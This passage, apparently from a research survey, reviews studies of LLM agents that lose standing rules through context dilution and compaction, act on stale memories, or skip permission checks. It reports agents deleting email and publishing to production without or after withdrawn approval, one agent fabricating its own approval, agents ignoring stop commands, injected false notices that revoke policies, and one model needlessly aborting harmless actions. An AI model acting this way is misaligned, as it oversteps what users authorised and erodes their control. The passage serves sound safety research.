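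Wang and colleagues suggest that the cases were too small for the links to matter much. Each case had only six older memories, and the model usually saw the new fact alongside the affected ones, so it could infer the consequences without the links. A larger store might show a clearer benefit, but nobody has tested PACMI on one.

The experiment gives a strong reason not to overwrite memories. A system that rewrote them in place got 42 percent of the questions about the past right, while PACMI got all of them right.

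PACMI's results can't show whether it invalidates too much, because every case has the same two-link chain and every item on the chain should change. A system that invalidated everything it could reach would make no mistakes. Wang and colleagues propose repeating the test with model-found links and with deliberately corrupted links. That would show how accurate PACMI remains when its links are as incomplete as StateGraph's.

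### Invalidating too much or too little

StateChangeBench does measure both errors. Over-invalidation is the share of items that should survive but that the system invalidates. Under-invalidation is the share of items further along the chain that should fall but that the system keeps. Removing parts of StateGraph shows how the two are connected:

| Version of StateGraph | Over-invalidation | Under-invalidation |
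|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| Doesn't follow links | 7.0% | 58.0% |
| Doesn't ask the counterfactual question | 19.0% | 13.0% |
| Doesn't check for other support | 21.0% | 10.0% |
| Marks every linked item it reaches as stale | 25.0% | 9.5% |

Marking everything as stale catches slightly more of the items that should fall than the more careful rule does, but it wrongly invalidates a quarter of those that should survive. The careful rule's small loss on these cases is clearer than the size of its benefit, since only four of the 50 cases were written specifically to test a second, independent reason.

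An agent that invalidates too much repeats finished work and abandons sound plans. Doyle and Wellman argued in 1990 that revising part of a large plan makes sense only when the expected benefit of finding and changing that part exceeds that of continuing with the original. By this standard, an agent could let a slightly doubtful restaurant suggestion stand but should recheck the basis for a large payment. StateGraph's "uncertain" status also lets an agent take the middle course of asking the user, although Sun and He's system showed how easily this leads to unnecessary questions.

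A system that tracks dependencies should treat rules and permissions differently from conclusions, linking each one to the decision of whoever issued it rather than to the reason for that decision. In the release example, the database freeze stays binding after the backup that prompted it has finished. But if StateGraph prompted the model to judge whether the freeze would still hold without the backup, the model might well output "no" and grade the link as strict, and the system would then drop the freeze.

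## Do rules that still bind survive a long task?

An agent can also lose a rule without any model or program judging that the rule has expired. An agent that forgets the database freeze on Thursday may change the production database that night, with nothing in its reasoning to indicate a problem.

Agents stop following rules that still apply during long tasks for two main reasons. In dilution, the rule is still in the context window but has less effect on the model's output as other text accumulates. In deletion, compaction replaces the history with a summary that leaves the rule out. A model that makes better use of its context could overcome dilution but not deletion, because the rule is no longer there.

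### Rules that fade in a long context

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested dilution with two kinds of rule. A commission rule requires the model to produce something, such as an incident number in every response. An omission rule forbids something, such as bullet points.

The agent had to debug a web application with simulated tools. Early on, it read a policy file containing three commission rules and five omission rules, all about formatting or wording. Routine prompts kept the conversation going until turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, when the user asked for a detailed report on the incident. A program then checked the report against all eight rules. Gamage ran 4,416 trials with 12 models. The table shows the percentage of reports that followed some of the rules.

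| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3: include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3: no bullet points | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| Mistral Large 3: no code blocks | 100 | 93 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 53 |
| Qwen 3.5: no bullet points | 60 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5: end with a set marker | 47 | 23 | 40 | 40 | 43 | 33 |
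| Gemma 4 31B: no bullet points | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The decline is steep but narrower than the paper's title suggests. Gamage has results for individual rules from only four of the 12 models, and most of the decline comes from models breaking the rule against bullet points. Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 3.5 obeyed the bans on the first person and the word "however" at least 90 percent of the time at every depth. Qwen 3.5 often broke a commission rule (one that requires an action) from the start, and Gemma 4 31B followed nearly every rule throughout. Whether a model keeps following a rule may therefore depend on how strong the forbidden habit is, as well as on whether the rule is a prohibition.

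The model's own replies may also contribute. Each time the model writes the incident number, its context gains another reminder to include it, while obeying a ban leaves no visible trace. Once the model breaks a ban on bullet points, its own bullet points become examples to copy. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this effect from dilution.

The longest conversation reached about 35,000 tokens, well short of filling a context window. In some trials, Gamage added about 10,000 tokens describing cloud-computing tools, and the models generally broke more rules. Neutral descriptions of similar length did less harm in the two models tested with them. The content of the extra text therefore seems to matter. Similarly, in Guo and Guo's access log, lines recording events did more damage than routine notes.

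Gamage suggests repeating the rules before a model reaches its "safe turn depth", which is about 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and 11 for Mistral Large 3, but the study doesn't test this remedy. "Safe" is too generous a word, because the model breaks the rule half the time at that depth. For a ban on disclosing passwords, a reminder at that point would come far too late. Gamage also notes that nobody has checked whether models stop following security rules at the same rate as formatting rules.

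*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence of dilution. The researchers gave models histories of about 100,000 tokens from agents using tools, sometimes with a rule at the start, such as a ban on sending emails for the user. The model then had to choose between a response that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. gpt-oss-120b chose the obedient response 46 percent of the time without the rule, 65 percent with the rule at the start of the history, and above 95 percent when the rule came right after a short summary. For two smaller models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-E4B, putting the rule at the start of the full history changed the rate by less than two percentage points.

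### The deleted inbox

Compaction starts when the history approaches a set length. The program running the agent uses a model, usually the agent's own, to summarize the work so far. The program then starts a new context with the summary and an instruction to continue. Messages the developer marked as permanent may also carry over, but the agent can no longer see the rest of the history.

The summary is usually very short. In tests by Wang and colleagues, compaction shrank 100,000-token histories by a factor of 182 on average. Their summaries were hardly longer than those of 10,000-token histories, so a rule in a longer history had to share about the same space with more material.

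In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had begun deleting her email without permission. According to her account, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which, she wrote, "it lost my original instruction". Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using.

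Yue made this diagnosis herself, and it may be incomplete. She had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive, but said she might have missed some. The loss of an earlier instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued despite repeated commands to stop, as reported in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could lead to such deletions in a similar situation. They gave gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but wait for approval. After about 100,000 tokens, the program compacted the history. The researchers continued from each of 20 summaries with five different prompts, such as "Keep going", none of which gave approval.

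The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations afterward. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Only five of the 20 summaries included it.

Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of continuations in which the agent deleted email from 30 to 13. In the remaining failures, the agent broke the rule even though the instruction was in its context. In one, it wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the tool that deletes messages.

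### Which rules summaries lose

Wang and colleagues use the term "side constraint" for an instruction from the user that governs how the agent does a task and still applies in later turns. Removing it leaves the main goal unchanged. They divide side constraints into five categories:

| Category | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Show me each message before you send it |
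| Information | What the agent may disclose or record | Keep my phone number out of all files |
| Process | How the agent reaches its answer | Search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several acceptable answers it gives | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Write numbers as words |

They wrote three constraints for each category and inserted them, one at a time, into long histories of chats, tool use and online research. Most histories were about 100,000 tokens long. The constraint came at the start and explicitly applied to the rest of the session. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether a reader could still recover the constraint from the new context.

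On average, only 17 percent of the constraints survived. This average includes two methods that don't use a language model to summarize. One of them keeps only the last five turns, so it is unlikely to preserve a rule given at the start. Without those two methods, the average is still only about 23 percent.

The results also varied widely with the type of history. Given longer histories and a prompt that reserves a section for constraints, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 percent of the constraints in the research histories but 7 percent in the chats. The chats were an unusually hard test because each history joined many separate conversations, an average of 128 at the standard length. However, even the best method kept only 29 percent of 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests.

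Process constraints survived least often, but every category lost some. A constraint's position also mattered. In the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b kept 36 percent of constraints from the start, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the end. Calling a constraint important helped, and so did repeating it, though the benefit of repetition leveled off after about 30 times. Users tend to state ground rules at the beginning of a task, where compaction is most likely to lose them.

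### From a lost rule to a broken one

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break rules that compaction removes. Each agent received a rule, did some routine work, and was then asked to do something the rule forbade. A program checked whether the agent carried out the forbidden action. The nine rules included company policies, such as a spending limit, and more general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number.

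When the full history was in context, none of the seven models broke a rule. The table shows how often they took the forbidden action when they had never received the rule and when they had received it before compaction. Each figure comes from 27 trials.

| Model | No rule given | Rule given, then compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
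| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 30% |

Whether agents followed a rule depended almost entirely on whether the summary kept it. In a larger analysis that also included text designed to interfere with the summary, agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but they broke it 38 percent of the time when the summary had dropped it.

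Dilution can't explain this. GLM-5.1 always obeyed the rule in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. When given a summary without the rule, it took the forbidden action 60 percent of the time, but it stopped when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Chen also gave agents summaries written by other models. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of trials with its own summaries, but in 53 percent with summaries from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke them in 93 percent of trials with its own summaries, but in only 13 percent with GLM-5.1's. A developer who tests an agent with one summarizer and later switches to a cheaper one could therefore cause more violations without changing the agent.

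Compaction raised violations of company policies by 50 percentage points and violations of general safety norms by 6 points. Models learn in training not to disclose Social Security numbers, so they can still follow that norm after losing the written rule, but training doesn't cover a particular company's requirement that purchases above $100 be approved.

Chen deliberately used short summaries, which makes the losses larger. When the summary limit rose from 15 to 300 words, the share of rules that survived rose from 23 to 88 percent and violations fell from 28 to 7 percent. Repeated compaction increases the losses, and violations reached 78 percent after four rounds.

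### Why benchmark scores miss the loss

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied stronger models on tasks that can take hours. Agents had to reproduce AI research papers, rebuild software without its source code, or train small language models. The researchers started compaction at different context lengths, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

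This made no measurable difference to task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored worse on the research papers at the lowest setting, with 0.38 compared to about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

The rules fared much worse. The software task prohibits copying the original program, using the internet and submitting work that isn't original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules, and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Later summaries are based on earlier ones, so an omitted rule rarely comes back.

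On average, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries left out 0.5 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's left out 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex's left out 2.7. Better models may therefore reduce the problem, but none of these studies includes the leading models of late 2026.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between users and a coding agent and extracted 269 instructions that still applied when compaction began. The next summary lost 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, 36 percent of those about how to work (such as pausing for review between stages), and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. When a second model judged the same summaries, losses were somewhat higher overall, but the same large gap remained.

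In total, 81 percent of the instructions survived, far more than in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The two results aren't directly comparable, because over a third of the instructions in the real sessions described the product itself, while Wang and colleagues used only side constraints and mostly smaller models.

Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the benchmarks' design. The goal stays the same, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent's work remains on disk. After compaction, an agent can open its files and see what it has built and what is missing. But the files don't show that the user wanted a review before each stage, or that one folder was off limits. If the summary omits such an instruction, the agent usually has nowhere else to find it.

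Most benchmarks also score only the finished product, so an agent that downloads forbidden source code can pass the same tests as one that writes its own. Salle and colleagues recalculated their scores on the software and training tasks, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The original scores stayed close to average however often the agent had compacted its history. The recalculated scores fell from 0.03 below average without compaction to 0.28 below with 32 or more compactions. Runs with many compactions are also longer, which gives agents more time to break a rule, so compaction may not be the cause.

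A more direct comparison was inconclusive, since the differences it found could be due to chance. In the software tasks, when a summary dropped a rule, agents later broke it 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent when a summary kept it. In the real sessions, the figures were 29 and 19 percent, counting only instructions that became relevant again. In 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs with violations, the agent broke a rule before any compaction.

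These results don't contradict Chen's, because Chen always followed compaction with a request that would break the rule, and in ordinary work such a request may never come. Half of the instructions that disappeared from the real sessions never came up again. The danger is greatest when a rule covers something rare but serious, because the agent may work for hours without any sign that the rule is gone.

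### Pinning rules outside the summary

The simplest remedy is to ask for summaries that keep the user's constraints. When Wang and colleagues added this request, the share of constraints that survived in the chat histories rose from 1 to 25 percent with gpt-oss-120b and from 3 to 38 percent with Qwen3-30B-A3B, but these rates are still far too low to rely on.

Pinning works better. The program stores the rules separately and puts them back into the context after every compaction, so they no longer depend on the summary. In Chen's main experiment, pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models with only about 47 tokens of pinned text. It also didn't make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99 percent of permitted actions, compared with 90 percent when the rule was only in the ordinary history.

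Chen's method needs a person or program to identify the rules first. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and extract any instruction meant to last. The program kept these instructions in a list attached to the summary. The list captured 90 to 95 percent of the inserted constraints. With the list, gpt-oss-120b chose the obedient response 93 to 96 percent of the time, up from about 54 percent.

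The extractor reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule that appears only in a policy file, like the one in Gamage's experiment. The retention score measures only whether the inserted constraint reached the list, so it doesn't show how often the list picks up instructions the user meant for a single task.

Removing a rule from the list is the larger problem. Wang and colleagues define a side constraint as lasting until someone revises or revokes it, or until its scope ends. Their extractor checks the existing list to avoid adding duplicates, but no step removes an entry. If an agent pins "no changes to the production database" on Tuesday without noting that the freeze ends on Friday, the rule will still return after every compaction the following Monday, with nothing to show that it has expired.

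An agent can keep following a rule even after the rule's stated end condition has been met. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete nothing until she confirms, then confirms an hour later. The next compaction may drop her confirmation while the program restores the instruction to wait. Models that read Guo and Guo's full log already tended to remember withdrawals and miss reinstatements, and a program that pins prohibitions without recording when they end would add to this tendency.

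Pinning a rule can also make it harder to withdraw. Chen tested a false notice, placed in a tool's output, that a pinned policy no longer applied. Agents broke the policy in only 2 percent of trials. That is the right response to a false notice, but the agents would probably have ignored a genuine one that arrived the same way. When a false message appeared to come from the operator, agents broke the policy in 17 percent of trials, or 10 percent if the pinned rule carried a label saying who could change it. Chen concludes that real changes should reach the program through a separate channel that text in the conversation can't imitate.

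Some pinned instructions give the agent more freedom. Wang and colleagues tested one constraint that tells the agent to run commands without asking for confirmation, and another that tells it to show every command and wait for approval. If a user gives the first for a quick cleanup and the second before more delicate work, a list of pinned instructions that only grows will contain both. If the user gives only the first, the agent may still be deleting files without asking long after the cleanup is over.

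## Do agents check that a constraint or permission is still current before they act?

Pinning a rule keeps it in the context window, but the people who set the rule can change it without telling the agent. The agent can't detect such a change by reading its context more carefully. It has to check a current record or ask someone, and experiments so far suggest that agents often do neither.

### Six memories and two checks

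In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Kazuki Nakayashiki tested whether a model checks that a prohibition is still current before acting. The model plays the growth agent of a fictional software company and inherits six one-line memories from earlier sessions. Each memory links to an archived record of the experiment behind it, but the model may request only two of these records.

According to one memory, the company should not repeat a discount that brought in 31 percent more new accounts, because renewals fell by 12 points. On day 68 of the scenario, the company reanalyzed the data, traced the fall in renewals to an error, withdrew this warning and approved discounts as a response to cheaper competitors, but nobody updated the memory. A model that requests the memory's source gets both the old record and the new one, so a single request is enough to discover the change.

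Each episode has two steps. On day 76, a competitor has launched a low entry price and new users are less active than before. The model selects records to read and gives a provisional choice of action. On day 79, the competitor cuts its price again, and the model reads the records and chooses one of five actions, with no further checks. Nakayashiki counts a decision as correct if it matches the current record, which here means offering the discount.

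The six models tested were Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and three versions of GPT-5.6. They asked for the source of the discount memory in 20.1 percent of episodes. Picking two records at random would have included it a third of the time. When the memory contained a neutral remark instead of the warning, the same models asked for its source 66.9 percent of the time. Models seem less likely to check a clearly stated prohibition because they treat it as settled.

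In the episodes where the company had withdrawn the warning, 77.3 percent of decisions followed the stale memory. The models understood the new discount record once they had it. They decided correctly in all 32 episodes in which they requested it, but in only 2 of the other 118. When Nakayashiki redirected one of the two checks to that record, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 of 150. Where the warning still held, the same change raised them from 149 to 150, so the models weren't simply taking the extra record as a hint to offer a discount.

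The models' choice of what to check was more reasonable than it looks from these numbers. On day 76, none of them intended to offer a discount, so a warning against discounts was irrelevant to their plans. The discount became attractive three days later, when they had no checks left. A real agent can often check again when its plans change, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would.

### Repeating the experiment

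| Test | Correct decisions when the model picked both records | Correct decisions with one check redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| New wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Choice of supplier | 38 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
| Choice of supplier, corrected | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Conditions in mixed order | 24 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| Ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

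In the supplier scenario, a memory warns against relying on a cheap vendor, but the vendor's deliveries have since become punctual. In the first version, the current contract had only three days left and the vendor needed six weeks to get started, so the models had a good reason to reject the vendor. Nakayashiki found the mistake while reading the models' explanations, changed one sentence and ran the test again.

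The gain from redirecting a check was close to the share of episodes in which the model had missed the record on its own. Among the ten additional models, Grok 4.6 missed it 12 percent of the time, Gemini 3.7 Flash 32 percent, and gpt-oss-120b every time. The miss rate also depended on the setup. Haiku 4.5 always missed the record in the first discount run and never missed it in the corrected supplier run. Llama 4 Maverick got some decisions right without reading the record, because in those cases it offered the discount about half the time, whether or not the warning still held.

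The number of checks matters a great deal too:

| Records the model could request | Episodes in which it requested the discount record | Expected from a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

So the models gave checking the prohibition a low priority but didn't avoid it. With four checks, redirecting one added only 11 percentage points to the share of correct decisions. An agent with few memories and plenty of time may therefore do fine. The two-check budget represents an agent that inherits hundreds of memories and can check only a small fraction of them.

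### A date doesn't help, but a sentence does

One possible remedy, showing the agent which sources have changed, does not tell it which changes matter to its decision. In one experiment, Nakayashiki gave three of the six memories a newer source record and displayed the date of the latest record next to every memory. The share of episodes in which models checked the discount memory went from 19.3 to 15.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. They checked one of the other changed memories more often than before.

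This is only weak evidence that dates don't help. The prompt told the models that the archive would return the original record for each memory, so a model that took this literally had no reason to expect a newer record. The result also doesn't rule out a small benefit from dates.

A one-sentence instruction worked much better. It told the model to prefer memories that state a limit or prohibition on one of the actions under consideration, without identifying the stale memory. Nakayashiki tested it when three of the six memories were prohibitions and only one of those prohibitions was out of date. With two checks, the models requested the stale memory's source in 99.7 percent of episodes instead of 10 percent, and correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. A similar sentence that told them to prefer the oldest memories had no effect.

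The models didn't learn from the instruction to recognize which prohibition was stale. With only one check, they picked the stale one 43.7 percent of the time, not far above the 33 percent expected from a random choice among the three. The stale prohibition also happened to concern the most tempting action, so following the instruction led the models to it. In a store with fifty prohibitions, an agent that followed the instruction could use all its checks on prohibitions that are still current.

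Nakayashiki (2026), in *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*, also found that the effect of such hints depends heavily on their wording. Each memory store had a field for what the model should verify first. The field identified the same record either by its ID or by describing it as one that could overturn a plan the model wasn't pursuing. Claude Opus 5 checked the record in all 40 episodes with the description alone, in none with the ID alone, and in 2 of 40 when the ID followed the description. The GPT-5.6 models followed both forms.

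Across 72 generated scenarios, adding the ID lowered the rate by 41 points for Opus 5 and 82 points for Claude Fable 5.1. The rate hardly changed for GPT-6 Astra and rose for Haiku 4.5. In a related test, the description led Opus 5 toward decisions that matched the current record but led Fable 5.1 away from them. Nakayashiki makes no claim about the cause. Developers therefore need to retest a sentence that works with one model before using it with another.

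The evidence on inherited memories is limited because all the replications are by the same author and use small memory stores in a few invented companies. They don't show how often real prohibitions go stale without anyone updating the memory. Redirecting a check requires already knowing which memory is wrong, so an agent couldn't do it. It only measures how much better the same two checks could work.

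### Choosing to check and actually checking

An agent may also recognize that an item needs checking and still not check it. In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, Li, Yao and Zheng (2026) gave models information from earlier conversations and a new situation in which it might be useful. For example, a restaurant was open one night, and the user wants to rely on that the following month. The model had to choose whether to store the information permanently, use it once, verify it with an outside source, or ask the user.

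In 18 of the 70 held-out cases, the right choice was to verify. When the models answered with a label, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "verify" in 16 of these cases and Gemma4-E4B in 13. When they had to select a tool, Sonnet 4.6 picked the one that checks a source in 10 cases and Gemma4-E4B in one. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell less, from 17 to 14. The two prompts also differed in wording and in the role they gave the model, so having to pick a tool may not fully explain the drop. Still, a test that uses only labels can overstate how often a model verifies.

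### Between seeing an approval and using it

Acting on a stale permission is usually worse than obeying a stale prohibition. An agent typically reads an approval, prepares, and then makes a lasting change, such as sending a message or publishing code. The approval can lapse while the agent is preparing.

Security researchers call the gap between checking information and using it "time of check to time of use". Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study it in language-model agents. They wrote 66 realistic tasks in which a file or other outside information could change after the agent checked it and before the agent used it. Their three defenses together lowered the share of runs with such a vulnerability from 12 to 8 percent.

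*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) extends this to cases in which only the permission changes. Suppose an agent prepares a deployment and the manager then withdraws approval. The software, its destination and its settings haven't changed, so a check of those three things will still pass. Published security advisories for agent products describe related failures. In most of the advisories Santos-Grueiro reviewed, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the others, the approval stayed usable after the facts it was based on had changed.

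Santos-Grueiro proposes "commit-time authorization", a check of five things at the moment of the action. The right-hand column applies them to the release example.

| Condition | What must be true at that moment | The test deployment on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | The approval is still in force and names this action | The manager hasn't taken it back |
| Current premises | The facts that the approval relied on still hold | The software is the version the manager saw |
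| Ready dependencies | Every step that had to come first is complete | The automated tests have finished |
| Exact match | The request is the one that the approval covers | It goes to the test environment, not to production |
| Eligible path | Nobody has canceled or replaced this line of work | The team hasn't dropped this release |

All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose the manager approves version 7 of the software, then approves version 8, then withdraws the approval for version 8. The approval for version 7 is still in force, and version 8 is the current software. A program that checked those two facts separately would let the agent deploy version 8, even though no approval in force covers it. If a second manager had also approved version 8, the withdrawal wouldn't matter.

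### With and without notice

Santos-Grueiro tested what agents do when a permission changes during a task, giving five models 18 tasks that involved making lasting changes through online services. The prompt allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent's first preparatory step, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent either received no signal, received a notice of the change, or could check the current status with a tool. The table shows how often agents finished the task by making an unauthorized change.

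| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's safety filter refused some of the requests.

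The first column overstates the problem, because in 22 of the 36 runs no tool could have revealed that the constraint or permission had changed, and the agent could avoid an unauthorized change only by failing to finish. In the other 14, rereading the relevant record would have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still made the unauthorized change in 8, Sonnet 5.5 in 9 and Gemma 4 in 13.

The other two columns are more direct evidence on this question. The three strongest models almost always respected a change they were told about. Most of Qwen2.5-7B's failures in runs with a notice happened because it sent the final change together with the preparatory step, before the notice could arrive. When the models had to check for themselves, only GPT-5.6 Sol did so reliably. It used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, compared with 12 for Sonnet 5.5 and none for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5.6 Sol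 and Sonnet 5.5 therefore differed in how often they checked, since both obeyed what they were told. Checking also didn't make GPT-5.6 Sol hold back unnecessarily, because it completed all 72 tasks in which nothing changed.

Even GPT-5.6 Sol didn't always check. In another test, agents fixed bugs in real software, tested the fixes and published them. After the agent had read the owner's approval to publish to production, the owner withdrew it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 had a command for checking the approval's status, but none of them used it before first trying to publish. In all 12 runs where nothing else stopped them, they published code to production without permission, though the code passed its tests.

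A benchmark that scores only the result would count these as successes. Santos-Grueiro confirmed this with three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of agents. Four of the models, in all 12 of their runs, made changes after the owner had withdrawn permission, and the official scoring program gave every run full credit.

### Why the last check has to be part of the action

An agent that checks a permission just before acting leaves less time for it to be withdrawn unnoticed, but still leaves some. Santos-Grueiro tested this with separate services for approvals and for the records being changed. Rereading both services caught approvals that the owner had already withdrawn, but missed every approval withdrawn between the rereading and the change.

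To ensure that an approval isn't withdrawn between the check and the change, the service that makes the change has to do both in one indivisible step. If a separate service holds the approval, that service can issue a single-use, short-lived pass for that exact action. Withdrawing the approval has no effect while the pass is valid, so a shorter lifetime is safer, but if it is too short, the pass may expire before the agent can use it.

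With this protection, no unauthorized change went through in the service tasks, but the design guaranteed that result because the service and the scoring program applied the same rule. In the publishing test, the three strongest models responded to a refusal by publishing to a staging area in 11 of 12 runs. The instructions named staging as the fallback, and the agents had separate approval to use it. In the other run, the agent stopped. A refusal at the last moment therefore doesn't have to ruin the task if the agent has another permitted option.

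The check also adds little time. Santos-Grueiro's version added less than a millisecond on average, compared with a simpler authorization program, to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. A bigger drawback is that conditions can be too broad. In some tests, an approval applied to a whole record at a particular version, so a change to a field unrelated to the task invalidated it. When 16 agents tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other 15 needed new approvals.

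### The cost of checking everything

Checking most remembered facts takes a search, a tool call or a question to a person, so an agent that checks everything may get little else done. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*. They ran 100 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, first with correct memories and then with stale ones. Their system, AMV-Guard, decides before each action whether to go ahead, check or decline.

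| Policy | Runs with a harmful action | Tasks completed | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 19.5% | 35.5% | 0 |
| Check everything | 8.5% | 11.0% | 5.60 |
| AMV-Guard | 10.0% | 28.0% | 2.09 |

Checking everything cut harm by more than half, but it also cut completed tasks by more than two thirds. It allowed only 55 percent of safe actions, presumably because imperfect checks raise false alarms. AMV-Guard was nearly as safe and completed far more tasks, though still fewer than an agent that never checked. Only part of the system ran in this test, and AMV-Guard's results differed only slightly from those of a simpler version.

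An agent with no way to check can be just as unhelpful. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, models had to commit or abort each action based on a prepared record. GPT-5.6 Sol committed 4 of the 215 actions that carried a warning, but it aborted all 54 harmless ones. Its stated reason was that it would need to check them first.

### When a check is worth its price

Whether an agent needs to check a memory before acting depends on the action as well as the memory. Wang and colleagues give the example of a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago, which may be good enough for sending printed documents but not for an expensive item.

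Let *p* be the probability that the remembered fact is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is, *D* the cost of declining to act, and *c* the price of a check. Suppose first that the check is always right. Acting without it costs *pL* on average. Checking costs *c*, plus *D* in the cases where the fact turns out to be wrong and the agent declines, which comes to *c* + *pD*. A check is therefore better than acting immediately when

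*p* × (*L* − *D*) > *c*

It must also be better than declining immediately, which requires *c* < (1 − *p*) × *D*.

Real checks make mistakes, which adds a complication. Suppose the address has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, declining costs $20 in delay and staff time, and a check costs $1 and is right 95 percent of the time. The average costs are then:

| Loss if the address is wrong | Act now | Check, then decide | Decline | Cheapest choice |
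|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $20 | Act |
| $2,000 | $200 | $13.80 | $20 | Check |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $21 | $20 | Decline |

In the first and last rows, the check can't change the decision. With $5 at stake, the agent should send the documents even if the check suggests the address is wrong. With $10,000 at stake, a confirmed address still has a 0.6 percent chance of being wrong, for an average loss of $58, so the agent should decline either way and leave the shipment to a person. A check is worth making only if some possible result would change what the agent does, so higher stakes don't always justify more checking.

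AMV-Guard applies the same reasoning to several facts and several possible checks at once. When Wang and colleagues kept the memory and the action the same and raised only the loss, it checked 0 percent of the low-loss cases, 15.8 percent of the medium ones and 62.8 percent of the high ones. Its weak point is its inputs, because someone has to supply the losses and the models' raw confidence was a poor guide to *p*. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it fell to 0.08 after the researchers adjusted the scores using past results.

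How much a memory's age affects *p* depends on how fast that kind of fact changes. If people move at random about once every five years, a sixty-day-old address has about a 3 percent chance of being out of date. If a stock level changes about once a month, a sixty-day-old figure has about an 86 percent chance of being out of date. An expiry date or the rank of the source, where the record includes them, would improve the estimate.

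Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, use a simpler rule that doesn't account for how quickly different things change. Their agent scores each belief by adding up its importance to the task, how directly the next action depends on it, the number of steps since the last check, and the agent's own uncertainty. Ten steps without a check therefore add as much to the score of a belief about a wall as to one about a door that people keep opening. The agent checks the highest-scoring belief if its score passes a threshold, and each check uses a step that could have gone toward the task. With GPT-4o mini, an older and small model, this rule gave the agent a more accurate picture of its surroundings than never checking did.

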